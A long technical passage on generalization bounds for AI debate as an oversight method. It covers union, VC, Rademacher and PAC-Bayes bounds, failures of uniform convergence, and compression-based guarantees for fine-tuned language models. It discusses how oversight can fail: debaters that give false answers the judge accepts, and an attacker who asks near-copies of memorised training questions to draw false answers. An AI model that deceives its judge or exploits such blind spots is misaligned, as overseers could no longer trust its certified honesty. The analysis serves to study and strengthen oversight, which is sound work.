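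This guarantee holds on every question, not just on average, and involves no equilibrium. It implies that 1 − H ≤ ρ^d·R, where R is the rejection rate under this protocol. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, dishonesty is at most 16 times the rejection rate, so guaranteeing at most 10% dishonesty requires R to be at most 0.625%. About 480 debates on fresh questions with no rejections would establish that with 95% confidence. This is a realistic aim because an honest proposer that can settle its own sub-claims and find stable arguments never loses.

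Li and colleagues also prove that the factor ρ^d is close to the best possible. Any checker that treats human judgment as a black box needs a number of judgments proportional to ρ^d to tell true claims of this kind from false ones, even with help from an honest opponent.

Both protocols treat the human judgment at the bottom of the debate as the truth. If the judge shares the proposer's misconceptions, 480 debates without a rejection could still certify false answers as honest.

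## Why these theorems give empty guarantees for large networks

The policy classes in the examples so far had a thousand members, or a single adjustable number. Debaters in practice are language models with billions of parameters. A fairly small one, with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each, has weights that occupy 64 billion bits, so it belongs to a class of 2^(64 billion) possible proposers. The class is finite, so the union bound applies, with ln K equal to about 44 billion. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires about 2.2 trillion judged debates (44 billion divided by 0.02), each on a different question. A judge who spent a minute on each would need about 4 million years.

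Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds only about 540 debates to the 2.2 trillion required, because nearly all of that requirement comes from the size of the class. With 10,000 judged debates, the margin is about 149,000 percentage points. The bound stays vacuous until the number of debates passes 22 billion, when the margin falls below 100 points. Even with one bit per parameter, the 10-point margin would require 139 billion debates. Adding an opponent of the same size doubles the 2.2 trillion.

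Bounds based on VC dimension need fewer questions, but still far too many. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* gives their standard form as a margin of about √(p/m), where p is the number of parameters. The bound is vacuous whenever p is at least m, so our debater would need more than 4 billion questions to get any guarantee.

All these calculations count proposers that no training run would reach. The natural fix is to count only the ones that training does reach, but this is surprisingly hard.

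### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps, can use the enormous capacity of large networks. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard image classifiers on this data with the usual settings.

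A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, fitted the random labels perfectly. It scored 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network fitted those perfectly too and scored 85.75% on test images. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% accuracy on random training labels for ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, without being tuned for the task.

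This experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. For a class that can produce every pattern of errors, the Rademacher bound guarantees only that the error on new images exceeds the training error by no more than 100 percentage points. The bound is just as empty for debate if each training question has one answer that the judge would accept and another that the judge would reject. A proposer that can memorise any assignment of these answers to questions can then produce every pattern of verdicts. This takes one bit of memory per question, and a language model with billions of parameters has more than enough capacity.

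The complexity depends on the network and the images but not on whether the labels make sense, so any bound built on it must hold for both training runs. One run had a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the other run too, even though its gap was only 14. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to uniform stability, which also ignores the labels. Uniform stability limits how much changing one training example can alter the trained model in the worst case.

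Memorising a training set doesn't require an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. The d weights turn each input into a single number, n thresholds separate these numbers, and n output weights set the labels one after another. For CIFAR-10 this is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

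Explicit regularization, meaning any deliberate restraint on training, made little difference. Randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. But the larger network still reached about 90% on random ImageNet labels with its regularizers on. AlexNet, an older design, was an exception and failed to fit random labels when Zhang and colleagues penalised large weights.

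Nobody can calculate the Rademacher complexity of a modern network exactly, because it involves a maximum over every function the network could compute. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses how well a network fits random labels as an empirical substitute.

### Bounds based on the size of the weights

The same network can fit both true and random labels, but it tends to have larger weights when the labels are random. A bound that depends on the size of the weights could therefore distinguish the two cases. Support vector machines, which are linear classifiers, already had such a bound. Their generalization gap is at most about ‖w‖/√m, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, even with infinitely many parameters.

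In 2017 two groups, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and Neyshabur and colleagues, derived similar bounds for deep networks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the version of Neyshabur and colleagues is

(B·d·√h / (γ·√m)) × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance from initialization).

Here B is the largest length of an input, and the network has d layers of h units. The margin γ is the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest score on nearly all training examples. A layer's spectral norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch its input, so the product of the norms limits how sharply the output can change. The last factor measures how far training moved the weights from their random starting values, relative to the size of each layer.

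Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured these quantities while varying the number of training examples, m. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. They stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew in proportion to m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by a factor of 2.7 but loosened the bounds by a factor of 4.8.

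The bounds grew with the number of training images, m, because the numerator grew faster than the √m in the denominator. The distance from initialization rose as at least m^0.4, and the product of spectral norms rose roughly in proportion to m. Even a crude VC bound improves with more data, although it is vacuous for these networks below 26 million images, since its margin is about 5,120/√m, ignoring constants.

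The growth depends on how the networks are trained. With updates on batches of 32 images, the bounds fell as m^(−0.23), though the test error fell about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds were almost flat. Small batches make each update noisier, which moves the weights further. At a fixed 16,384 training images, switching from large to small batches slightly reduced the test error but increased the bounds by a factor of about 100.

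One could try measuring distance from a better centre than the starting point. To test this, Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same start on different samples, and found that the distance between them also grew with m. Every network on the straight line between the two had about the same test error. Training explores a wide region of good networks, and these bounds become looser as the region gets wider, even though the networks throughout it are good.

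### A failure that no choice of class can repair

A better measure of size might still have worked, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the best result that any uniform convergence bound could give, even one designed with full knowledge of the training algorithm. Their definition discards a set of possible training samples with total probability at most δ, chosen to make the bound as small as possible, and keeps only the models that the algorithm learns from the remaining samples. A smaller class would leave out models that training produces from those samples. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the largest absolute difference between a model's expected error and its error on a sample, over all pairs of a kept model and a remaining sample.

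They then describe a linear classifier for which even this bound fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates and N noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, so the signal alone determines the label. The noise is Gaussian and independent of the label, with variance 32/N in each coordinate.

The classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each training example. Its weights are then the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2mu, which points in the right direction. The noise weights become the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, and contain no information about new inputs.

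The classifier's score on an example is its output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means a correct classification. The signal contributes 2mu · 2u = 4 to the score on every input. On a training example, the noise also contributes about 32, because the example's noise vector, whose squared length is about 32, is part of the noise weights. On a new example, the noise vector is nearly perpendicular to those weights and contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/N), or about 1 with N = 1,000m.

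| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | typically within 1 or 2 of zero | usually positive |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no errors on its training set and about 4 errors per 100,000 new examples. But if we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, it misclassifies every one. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so this new data set is exactly as probable as the original.

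The proof needs a training set S with four properties: S is among the kept samples, its noise-negated version S′ is too, the classifier learned from S has expected error at most ε, and that classifier misclassifies all of S′. Each property fails with probability at most δ, including the second, since S′ has the same distribution as S. The probability that any of them fails is at most 4δ, so if δ is below ¼, some S has all four. The class contains the classifier learned from this S, which has expected error at most ε but error 1 on the kept sample S′. The bound must cover the difference between these two errors, so it is at least 1 − ε, even though the true generalization gap is at most ε.

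With the numbers above, the best uniform convergence bound guarantees only that the gap is below about 99.996 points, though the actual gap is about 0.004 points. Discarding unlucky samples doesn't help, because each classifier has its own bad data set and we can discard only one small set of samples for the whole class. Letting the bound vary from one classifier to another doesn't help either, since nearly every classifier that training produces has a bad data set among the kept samples.

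Nagarajan and Kolter also found a bad data set for a trained neural network. The inputs were points spread evenly over two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units learned to separate the classes from m training examples, with m between 4,000 and 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m. To build the bad data set, they moved each training point along its radius to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting set has the same distribution as ordinary data, yet the network misclassified it completely, even with 60,000 points.

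In so many dimensions, a new point is usually about 1.4 or more away from any given training point, but the moved copy of a training point is only 0.1 away from the original. This suggests that the learned boundary between the classes bends around the training points and so misclassifies their copies, while new points almost never land in the bends. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has microscopic fluctuations specific to the training set.

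The complete misclassification is proved for the linear classifier but only observed for the spheres, where it also depends on the setup. With an outer radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the altered data set perfectly, so the argument doesn't apply.

### Which direction of error matters

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the proof relies on a good classifier doing badly on an unusual sample. To guarantee good performance, we need only rule out bad classifiers that do well on the training sample. The pruned class in the linear example contains no bad classifiers, because each has an expected error of at most ε. Its expected error therefore can't exceed its training error by more than ε. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result applies only to two-sided bounds, but point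 out that existing techniques produce two-sided bounds. They show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with fixed weights are among these.

The one-sided escape relies on already knowing that the classifiers are good. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) require the same bound to also work for a second distribution, in which the signal points the other way. This is reasonable, because someone who designs a bound doesn't normally know the right answers in advance. The class must then include classifiers learned from the second distribution, and some of those look excellent on data from the first.

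In the linear example, suppose we reverse the signals in a training set from the first distribution and keep the noise and labels. A classifier trained on the altered set has signal weights −2mu and the same noise weights as before. Its scores on the original training set are about −4 + 32 = 28, so it makes no errors there. On new examples from the first distribution, its scores are about −4, and it is wrong almost every time. Glasgow and colleagues prove that one-sided bounds fail in this way for classifiers whose margin is close to the largest possible, both in a linear setting and for a two-layer network.

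The objection is weaker for debate, because the equilibrium argument uses uniform convergence in both directions, one for each player. The argument also covers every deviation in the policy class, including policies that training would never produce. Restricting the class to the debaters that training reaches may tighten a bound on the rejection rate R, but it doesn't prove that an untried opponent couldn't do better.

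### Bounds that work where uniform convergence fails

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the theory to a stand-in for the learned model. Write θ for the learned model and Q for the stand-in, which may make random choices. On average over training samples, the generalization gap of θ splits into three parts:

R(θ) − R̂(θ) = [R(θ) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(θ)].

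Uniform convergence then has to control only the middle part, and only for the class of stand-ins.

In one of their examples, an input is a string of, say, 100 bits, and the label is whether at most half of them are ones. The learned classifier is correct on every input except the mirror images of its training inputs, in which every bit is reversed. It is also correct on any mirror image that is in the training set. With 1,000 training inputs its error rate is negligible, since there are 2^100 possible strings. But the set of mirror images is as likely to be drawn as the training set itself, so two-sided uniform convergence fails, as it did for the noise-negated data.

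The stand-in erases the first k bits of every training input and refills them at random each time a new input arrives. On average it is as accurate as the original classifier, but its errors are no longer predictable. It errs on a given mirror image with a probability of about 2^(−k), whereas the original is almost certain to err. Erasing 20 of the 100 bits is enough to prove that the original classifier's average generalization gap is at most 1.4 points, although the VC dimension of its class is at least 1,000.

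This shows that the theory can still work in the kind of case where it seemed to fail. But the construction requires knowing exactly where the classifier makes its mistakes, and we don't know this for a trained debater.

Another approach is to compare only models that fit the sample perfectly. This excludes the troublesome pair in the linear example, because the classifier learned from S misclassifies every point in S′. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves such a bound for linear regression on Gaussian data, based on the size of the weights. The bound explains some cases of benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and still predicts well.

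Glasgow and colleagues also prove a positive result without using uniform convergence. In some of the settings where uniform convergence fails, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum generalizes well, while one with half the maximum margin may fail completely. A near-maximal margin requires a mixture of signal and memorised noise. The noise may account for most of the margin on training examples, but its influence on a new example is only about √(n/d) times as large, for n examples in d dimensions. The signal influences both equally, so it can still determine the answer on the new example.

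All of these bounds make assumptions about the data, and some such assumption seems unavoidable. Bartlett and Long prove a limit on generalization bounds for linear regression with noisy labels, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. They compare two settings. In the first, inputs never repeat, so the memorised noise does little harm and the excess error shrinks as 1/√n. In the second, all inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set. New inputs then often coincide with training inputs, so the learner repeats the noise and its excess error stays above a constant. After averaging the labels of repeated inputs, the learned predictors look statistically the same in both settings. A valid bound computed only from the predictor, the sample size and the confidence level must therefore be large in both, provided that it doesn't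 get much worse with more data.

Suppose a debater has memorised a few mistaken verdicts that the judge gave at random on training questions. This matters little if users nearly always ask new questions, but a lot if they keep asking the ones in the training set. You could tell which is the case from a log of users' questions, but not from the debater's weights.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves more broadly that, for models with many more parameters than examples, no bound computed from only the training set and the learned model can be close to the true error for every algorithm and every distribution. Using knowledge of the algorithm only partly helps, because if the algorithm learns well on certain distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all of them.

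Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. This is relevant to debate because reinforcement learning for language models often penalises drift from the starting model. Explicit regularisation would not always help, however. In the setting of Glasgow and colleagues, the memorised component needs smaller weights than the signal to achieve the same margin, so a penalty on large weights favours memorisation.

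Researchers have not settled on a replacement for uniform convergence. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) observes that bounds based on stability can also be vacuous for networks that fit their training data exactly. It argues that we shouldn't expect any single classical mechanism to explain all the generalization we see, and tries to identify which cases stability can explain.

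### An empty bound is not a bad debater

An empty bound doesn't show that the debater fails to generalize, or that no bound can work. The two small Inception networks had the same architecture and therefore the same empty bound, yet one scored 86% on new images and the other 10%. Likewise, the margin of 149,000 points for our 4-billion-parameter debater is no evidence that it has memorized its training questions. About 150 debates on fresh questions would be far better evidence of whether it generalizes.

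Applied to those 150 debates, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid and useful bound for a debater of any size once training has finished. Bounds that use the training data alone can also work, as Glasgow and colleagues and Negrea and colleagues show for small models, and some PAC-Bayes bounds give non-vacuous guarantees for compressed or randomised versions of large networks. The impossibility results rule out only certain kinds of bound, such as a two-sided bound that holds uniformly over everything training might produce, or a bound that is tight for every distribution.

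We can also estimate the error on new inputs without a capacity measure or new labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports that, on standard image benchmarks, two copies of a network trained with different random choices disagree on unlabelled inputs at a rate close to their test error. The thesis proves that this holds if the networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning that a label favoured by a share q of them is correct about a share q of the time. For debate, this suggests comparing the answers of two separately trained proposers on new questions, which requires no judging. But if both have learned the same falsehood from the same judge, they will agree on it, so the calibration condition fails and the error estimate is too low.

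### Ordinary-looking questions that defeat the debater

The bad data set, constructed to prove a theorem, also illustrates a possible weakness in a trained debater. The linear classifier is wrong on about 4 in 100,000 new inputs, so finding an error by trying random inputs would take about 25,000 attempts. Someone who has the training set can produce one on the first attempt by reversing the noise in any example. The resulting set of inputs has the same distribution as ordinary data, so a filter for unusual inputs would be no more likely to reject them than ordinary inputs.

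Something similar could happen in debate. Suppose one training question asks whether a tenant can leave a lease early, and the answer is yes because of a break clause on page nine. The proposer memorises the answer instead of learning to look for the clause. The opponent, which has trained on the same question, learns that objecting to this answer never wins the debate. Now someone asks about an otherwise identical lease that has no break clause. The proposer still answers yes, the opponent raises no serious objection, and the judge accepts a false answer.

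The honesty rate H can be high despite such failures, because H is an average over the question distribution D. If D covers an enormous variety of leases, near-copies of training questions will almost never come up by chance, and a held-out test of 10,000 questions would probably contain none. But an attacker who knows or can guess some of the training questions can ask near-copies on purpose, and a debater with an honesty rate of 99.99% could give a false answer to every one.

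The opponent offers little protection because it only looks for flaws in an answer to a given question. Something else has to search for questions that the proposer gets wrong. In the lease example, the opponent fails on the same question as the proposer.

The evidence that debaters have this weakness is indirect, because it comes from classifiers trained on artificial data. Even there, the network classified the altered points accurately when the outer sphere had radius 2. Developers could check a debater by changing the decisive detail in a sample of its training questions, working out the new correct answers, and running the debates again.

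## Guarantees computed for compressed language models

The union bound for K proposers gives each of them an equal share, δ/K, of the failure probability δ. Unequal shares work just as well. Before drawing any questions, we give each proposer θ a weight P(θ), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow Hoeffding's inequality to fail for θ with probability δ·P(θ). These probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every proposer satisfies

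R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + √( (ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

If every weight is 1/K, this is the earlier bound with its ln K term. Otherwise each proposer's margin depends on its own weight, not on the number of alternatives. The inequality holds for all proposers at once, so training may search the whole class by any method, and the bound depends only on the weight of the proposer it selects. Statisticians call P the prior.

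### What a bit costs

The usual prior gives more weight to proposers with shorter descriptions. Suppose we write each proposer as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. A proposer with an L-bit string can then have weight 2^(−L), because the weights in any such code add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). A proposer's compression size, C, is the number of bits in its compressed file. The string also needs a short preamble that gives this length, so ln(1/P(θ)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. For a margin of 10 points, each extra bit adds about 35 to the number of questions needed.

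A debater with 4 billion 16-bit weights would still need 2.2 trillion questions if we had to describe all its weights. But debate training normally starts from an existing base model. If its developers finished it before anyone drew the questions, the decoder can include the base model, and C counts only the bits needed to record what debate training changed.

This accounting separates true labels from random ones, which the classical measures could not do. A debater needs about m bits to memorise m random yes-or-no verdicts. Its penalty is then about √(ln 2 / 2), or 59 percentage points, however large m is, so the bound never drops below the 50% error rate of random guessing. A debater that has learned a rule needs no extra bits as m grows, so its penalty shrinks.

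PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single models to distributions over models. Suppose a system draws new parameters from a distribution Q each time it answers. David McAllester's version replaces ln(1/P(θ)) with KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q, and replaces ln(1/δ) with the slightly larger ln((2 + √(2m))/δ). The bound holds for every Q at once. If Q always picks the same θ, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(θ)). A more spread-out Q takes less information to specify, so the penalty is smaller for a model whose neighbours in the space of weights perform about as well.

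### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this last property to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with millions of weights to sort handwritten digits into two groups. They then ran gradient descent from the trained weights to find the distribution Q with the lowest bound. The bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%, compared with about 3% for a bound computed from held-out images on the same task. Their guarantee applied to the randomised network, not the original one.

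A year later, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained a bound for a much larger image classifier by compressing it with standard engineering tools. The bound was non-vacuous but far from tight. A tight bound would have required compressing the classifier to a file about ten times smaller.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) computed the first bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch, changing the weights only within a small random subspace. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, because the words within a document depend on each other.

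The bound guaranteed that the compressed model mispredicts at most 96.41% of next tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the same architecture trained normally was vacuous.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to debate training. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, a task where guessing is wrong half the time. They could guarantee an error rate of at most 35% when they started from the pretrained model, but only 72% when they started from random weights. The pretrained model had already learned most of what the task requires, and the bound's penalty for complexity doesn't include what was learned in pretraining.

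Later work tightened the bounds for pretraining. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) gave bounds for models with 70 billion parameters by treating tokens, instead of documents, as the data points. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derived bounds that improve as models grow, provided the data grow in proportion. These results are about predicting text, but debate training rewards whole answers.

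### A bound for reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues extended compression bounds to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and training reinforces the answers that pass. The extension is difficult because a language model samples its answers, so its reward on a question is random, and the distribution of that reward changes with the model.

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Ordinary sampling picks a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. The Gumbel-max trick produces the same probabilities by adding random noise to each token's score divided by the temperature, then picking the token with the highest total. The noise is drawn independently for each token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. If "yes" scores 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) above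 "no" at temperature 1, then "no" wins only if its noise exceeds that of "yes" by more than 1.1. This happens a quarter of the time, which matches the 3 to 1 odds under ordinary sampling.

The noise doesn't depend on the model, so we can imagine drawing all of it before training. Each answer is then a fixed function of the question, the noise and the model's update, just as drawing ω in advance made each debate a fixed function of the policies.

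Zhu and colleagues split the generalization gap into two parts. One is the difference between the model's expected reward on new questions and its expected reward on the m training questions. The other is the error from estimating the latter with only n sampled answers per question. They bound each part with Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound, allowing each to fail with probability δ/2. If a wrong answer counts as a rejection, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update of compression size C satisfies

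R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The first factor is 2 with one answer per question and 1.125 with 64 answers. A more direct argument reduces it to 1 for any n, so the doubled penalty for single answers is a product of the proof. For a fixed model, the share of rejections among its n answers to a question is between 0 and 1, these shares are independent across questions, and their mean is R. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly to the m shares.

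### Teacher, student and a very small file

The bound depends on the final model, not on how training found it, so Zhu and colleagues could use a large model update while searching for a good model and a tiny one in the final model. Their base model was Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters. They first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with LoRA, a method that freezes the base weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

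They then trained a student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at every token. The student's update, in a format called TinyLoRA, has 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into changes to the weights.

Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. For mathematics, the 3,984 rounded numbers took 7,642 bits, the list of five values took 80, and recording the number of values, chosen from ten options, took 4. The total of 7,726 bits is about an eight-millionth of the 64 billion bits in the full weights. The files for programming and general knowledge were less than half as large, because over 80% of their numbers rounded to the same value near zero.

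Zhu and colleagues tested the method in four domains with δ = 0.05. To estimate R̂, they sampled 4,096 questions from each domain and 64 answers to each question. This sampling adds about 2 points to the penalty. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6–11 points below the student's.

The table applies their formula to the published file sizes. The third column includes the penalty for sampling 4,096 questions. The last two columns are for the case where only 10,000 questions are available and all are used.

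| Domain | Questions | Update (bits) | Penalty in the study | 10,000 questions, 64 verdicts each | 10,000 questions, 1 verdict each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points | 58 points | 104 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 | 39 | 69 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 | 40 | 72 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 | 59 | 105 |

With 10,000 questions, the penalty is around 50 points even with 640,000 verdicts. The direct argument gives 35 to 53 points, however many verdicts each question has. Spreading the verdicts over more questions lowers the penalty far more. With 640,000 mathematics questions and one verdict on each, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives 13 points instead of 58.

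Each stage of the pipeline contributed to the result. When Zhu and colleagues skipped distillation and trained the tiny update directly by reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15 points on average. An ordinary LoRA update to the 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds. With a 2-billion-parameter model and the smallest LoRA update, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the base model's accuracy.

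Each stage of training ran for 200 steps with 64 questions per step, so a teacher and its student together used at most 25,600 questions from the large pools, excluding trial runs to choose the learning rate. The theorem permits counting the whole pool because the unused questions come from the same distribution. But if the mathematics pool had contained only those 25,600 questions, the penalty would have been about 36 points before any subsampling. The unused questions could also have served as a held-out test. One answer to each of 4,096 fresh questions gives a margin of 1.9 points, with no penalty for compression size.

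The guarantee also requires the base model to be independent of the sampled questions. Independence is hard to check for public data. The mathematics questions come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026, so the base model may have seen some of them. A developer who wants a firm guarantee should draw new questions after freezing the base model.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound applies only to questions from the training distribution, and that nobody has shown that much larger models can keep their performance with such small updates.

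### One bit per comparison

Another way to shorten the description is to limit how much information training takes from the data. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) make random changes to a model, compare each changed model with the best one so far on the whole training set, and use only the outcome. With a fixed random seed, b yes-or-no outcomes can lead to at most 2^b final models. Each comparison therefore adds one bit to the description length in the union bound, even if a change alters hundreds of thousands of weights at full precision.

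For GSM8K, which has 7,473 school mathematics problems for training, Labiad and colleagues calculate that 100 to 150 comparisons are allowed. At 150 comparisons, the margin is about 8.5 points. Over five runs of that length, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 80.0% to 82.9% on test problems, while the base Llama 3.1-8B model stayed at about 55%. These gains are smaller than the margin, so the bound alone couldn't establish that the tuned model is better than the original. The larger updates of Zhu and colleagues needed more bits but improved the models enough to show a gain.

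For debate, 10,000 questions and a 10-point margin would allow 283 comparisons, split between the proposer and the opponent. Judging each new candidate on every question would take about 2.8 million verdicts. The bound depends only on the number of comparison outcomes, so each comparison could instead use 100 random questions, for a total of about 28,000 verdicts. But with so few debates per comparison, chance would decide many of the outcomes.

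### Extending the bound to two debaters

Zhu and colleagues train one model against a fixed checker. The extension to a pair of debaters is not in their paper, but it takes only a few lines. Let C₁ and C₂ be the compression sizes of the proposer's and the opponent's updates, and give the pair the weight P(θ)·P(φ). For a fixed pair and a fixed judge, the shares of rejections on different questions are independent and have mean R. Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair satisfies

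R ≤ R̂ + √( ((C₁ + C₂)·ln 2 + 2·ln C₁ + 2·ln C₂ + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

We count the bits for both updates because the verdict depends on both players. An opponent adds no bits if developers froze it before drawing the questions or trained it on other questions. If one network plays both roles with a single update, we need to describe that update only once.

| Updates | Total bits | Penalty at 10,000 questions | Questions for a 10-point penalty |
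|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 80 bits | 160 | 8 points | 6,600 |
| Two the size of the programming student | 6,852 | 49 points | 239,000 |
| Two the size of the mathematics student | 15,452 | 73 points | 537,000 |

The judge's randomness acts as noise in the environment. Zhu and colleagues allow such noise if someone can draw it in advance, as with an AI judge that samples from a fixed seed. A person's moods and lapses don't come from a seed, but compressed updates form a finite class, for which the union bound requires independence between questions rather than shared noise. A judge who remembers the training debates, or grows stricter during the session, would violate that independence, so the final debates should go to judges who took no part in training. If the judge is a model trained on the same questions, its update must be added to the total.

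As before, R̂ refers to the finished pair, here after rounding and compression, so someone has to judge new debates between the final players on the training questions. If one debate replaces each checked answer, the schedule of Zhu and colleagues would take about 102,000 verdicts to train the teachers and none for distillation. Their evaluation would take another 262,000, which at a minute per verdict is more than two years of full-time work for one person. At the same rate, judging one debate on each of the 4,096 questions would take about 68 hours.

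A sharper inequality helps when rejections are rare. For two rates q and p, define

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The sharper bound is the largest R for which kl(R̂‖R) is at most B/m, where B is the whole numerator under the square root above. Dziugaite and Roy used a PAC-Bayes version of it. For two updates the size of the programming student, a training rejection rate of 1% and 240,000 questions, the square-root formula guarantees a rejection rate of at most 11%, and the sharper bound guarantees at most 4.4%. With 10,000 questions, the sharper bound only lowers the guaranteed maximum from 50% to 41%.

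A held-out test gives a better guarantee for the finished pair of players, but only for that pair. The compression bound also applies to opponents that nobody has trained, which the equilibrium argument requires. With 80-bit updates, each player has 2^80 possible updates, and about 26,000 questions are enough to keep the training payoff within 5 points of the expected payoff for every pair. By comparison, 3,500 questions covered only 1,000 policies.

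### Verdicts are not truth

In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a program compares each answer with a known solution or runs it against tests, so if the checks are reliable, a low rejection rate means that most answers are correct. In debate, the bound limits only the rejection rate R, and the dishonesty rate can exceed R by as much as F, the rate of false answers that the judge accepts. The debater in the earlier example wins 99% of its training debates, loses 3% of new ones and answers dishonestly on 10% of new questions. A certificate that its rejection rate is at most 4.4% would be correct but would not reveal the 10% dishonesty rate.

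A bound on the judge's errors could fill the gap, because F can't exceed the rate at which the judge gives wrong verdicts on the final pair's debates. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) computes such bounds for models that classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, using human labels as the truth. Its smallest update to an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits, made up of a 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale. Updates of this kind gave non-vacuous bounds with as few as 792 labelled examples. Ordinary LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest data set, and their bounds were vacuous even with 300,000 examples.

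On that data set, the smallest updates had guaranteed error rates between 17% and 23%, which would be too high to certify a debater that is honest 90% of the time. The guarantee also holds only while the system that writes the responses stays the same. Debate training changes the debaters at every step and rewards the proposer for finding false answers that the judge accepts, so a certificate from before training wouldn't cover later debates. Developers would need true labels for debates between the fully trained debaters, and could use those labels to count the false acceptances directly.

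## Mistake bounds when debate is treated as online learning

The bounds so far use a record of verdicts to limit how much worse the verdicts on new questions can be. Debaters in training must first learn which arguments will sway the judge, and they can only do so by trying some and seeing the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues study how many wrong answers this process leads to. They treat debate as online learning, in which questions arrive one at a time, possibly from an adversary, and the learner must answer each before seeing the next. They seek a mistake bound, which limits the total number of wrong answers over any sequence of questions.

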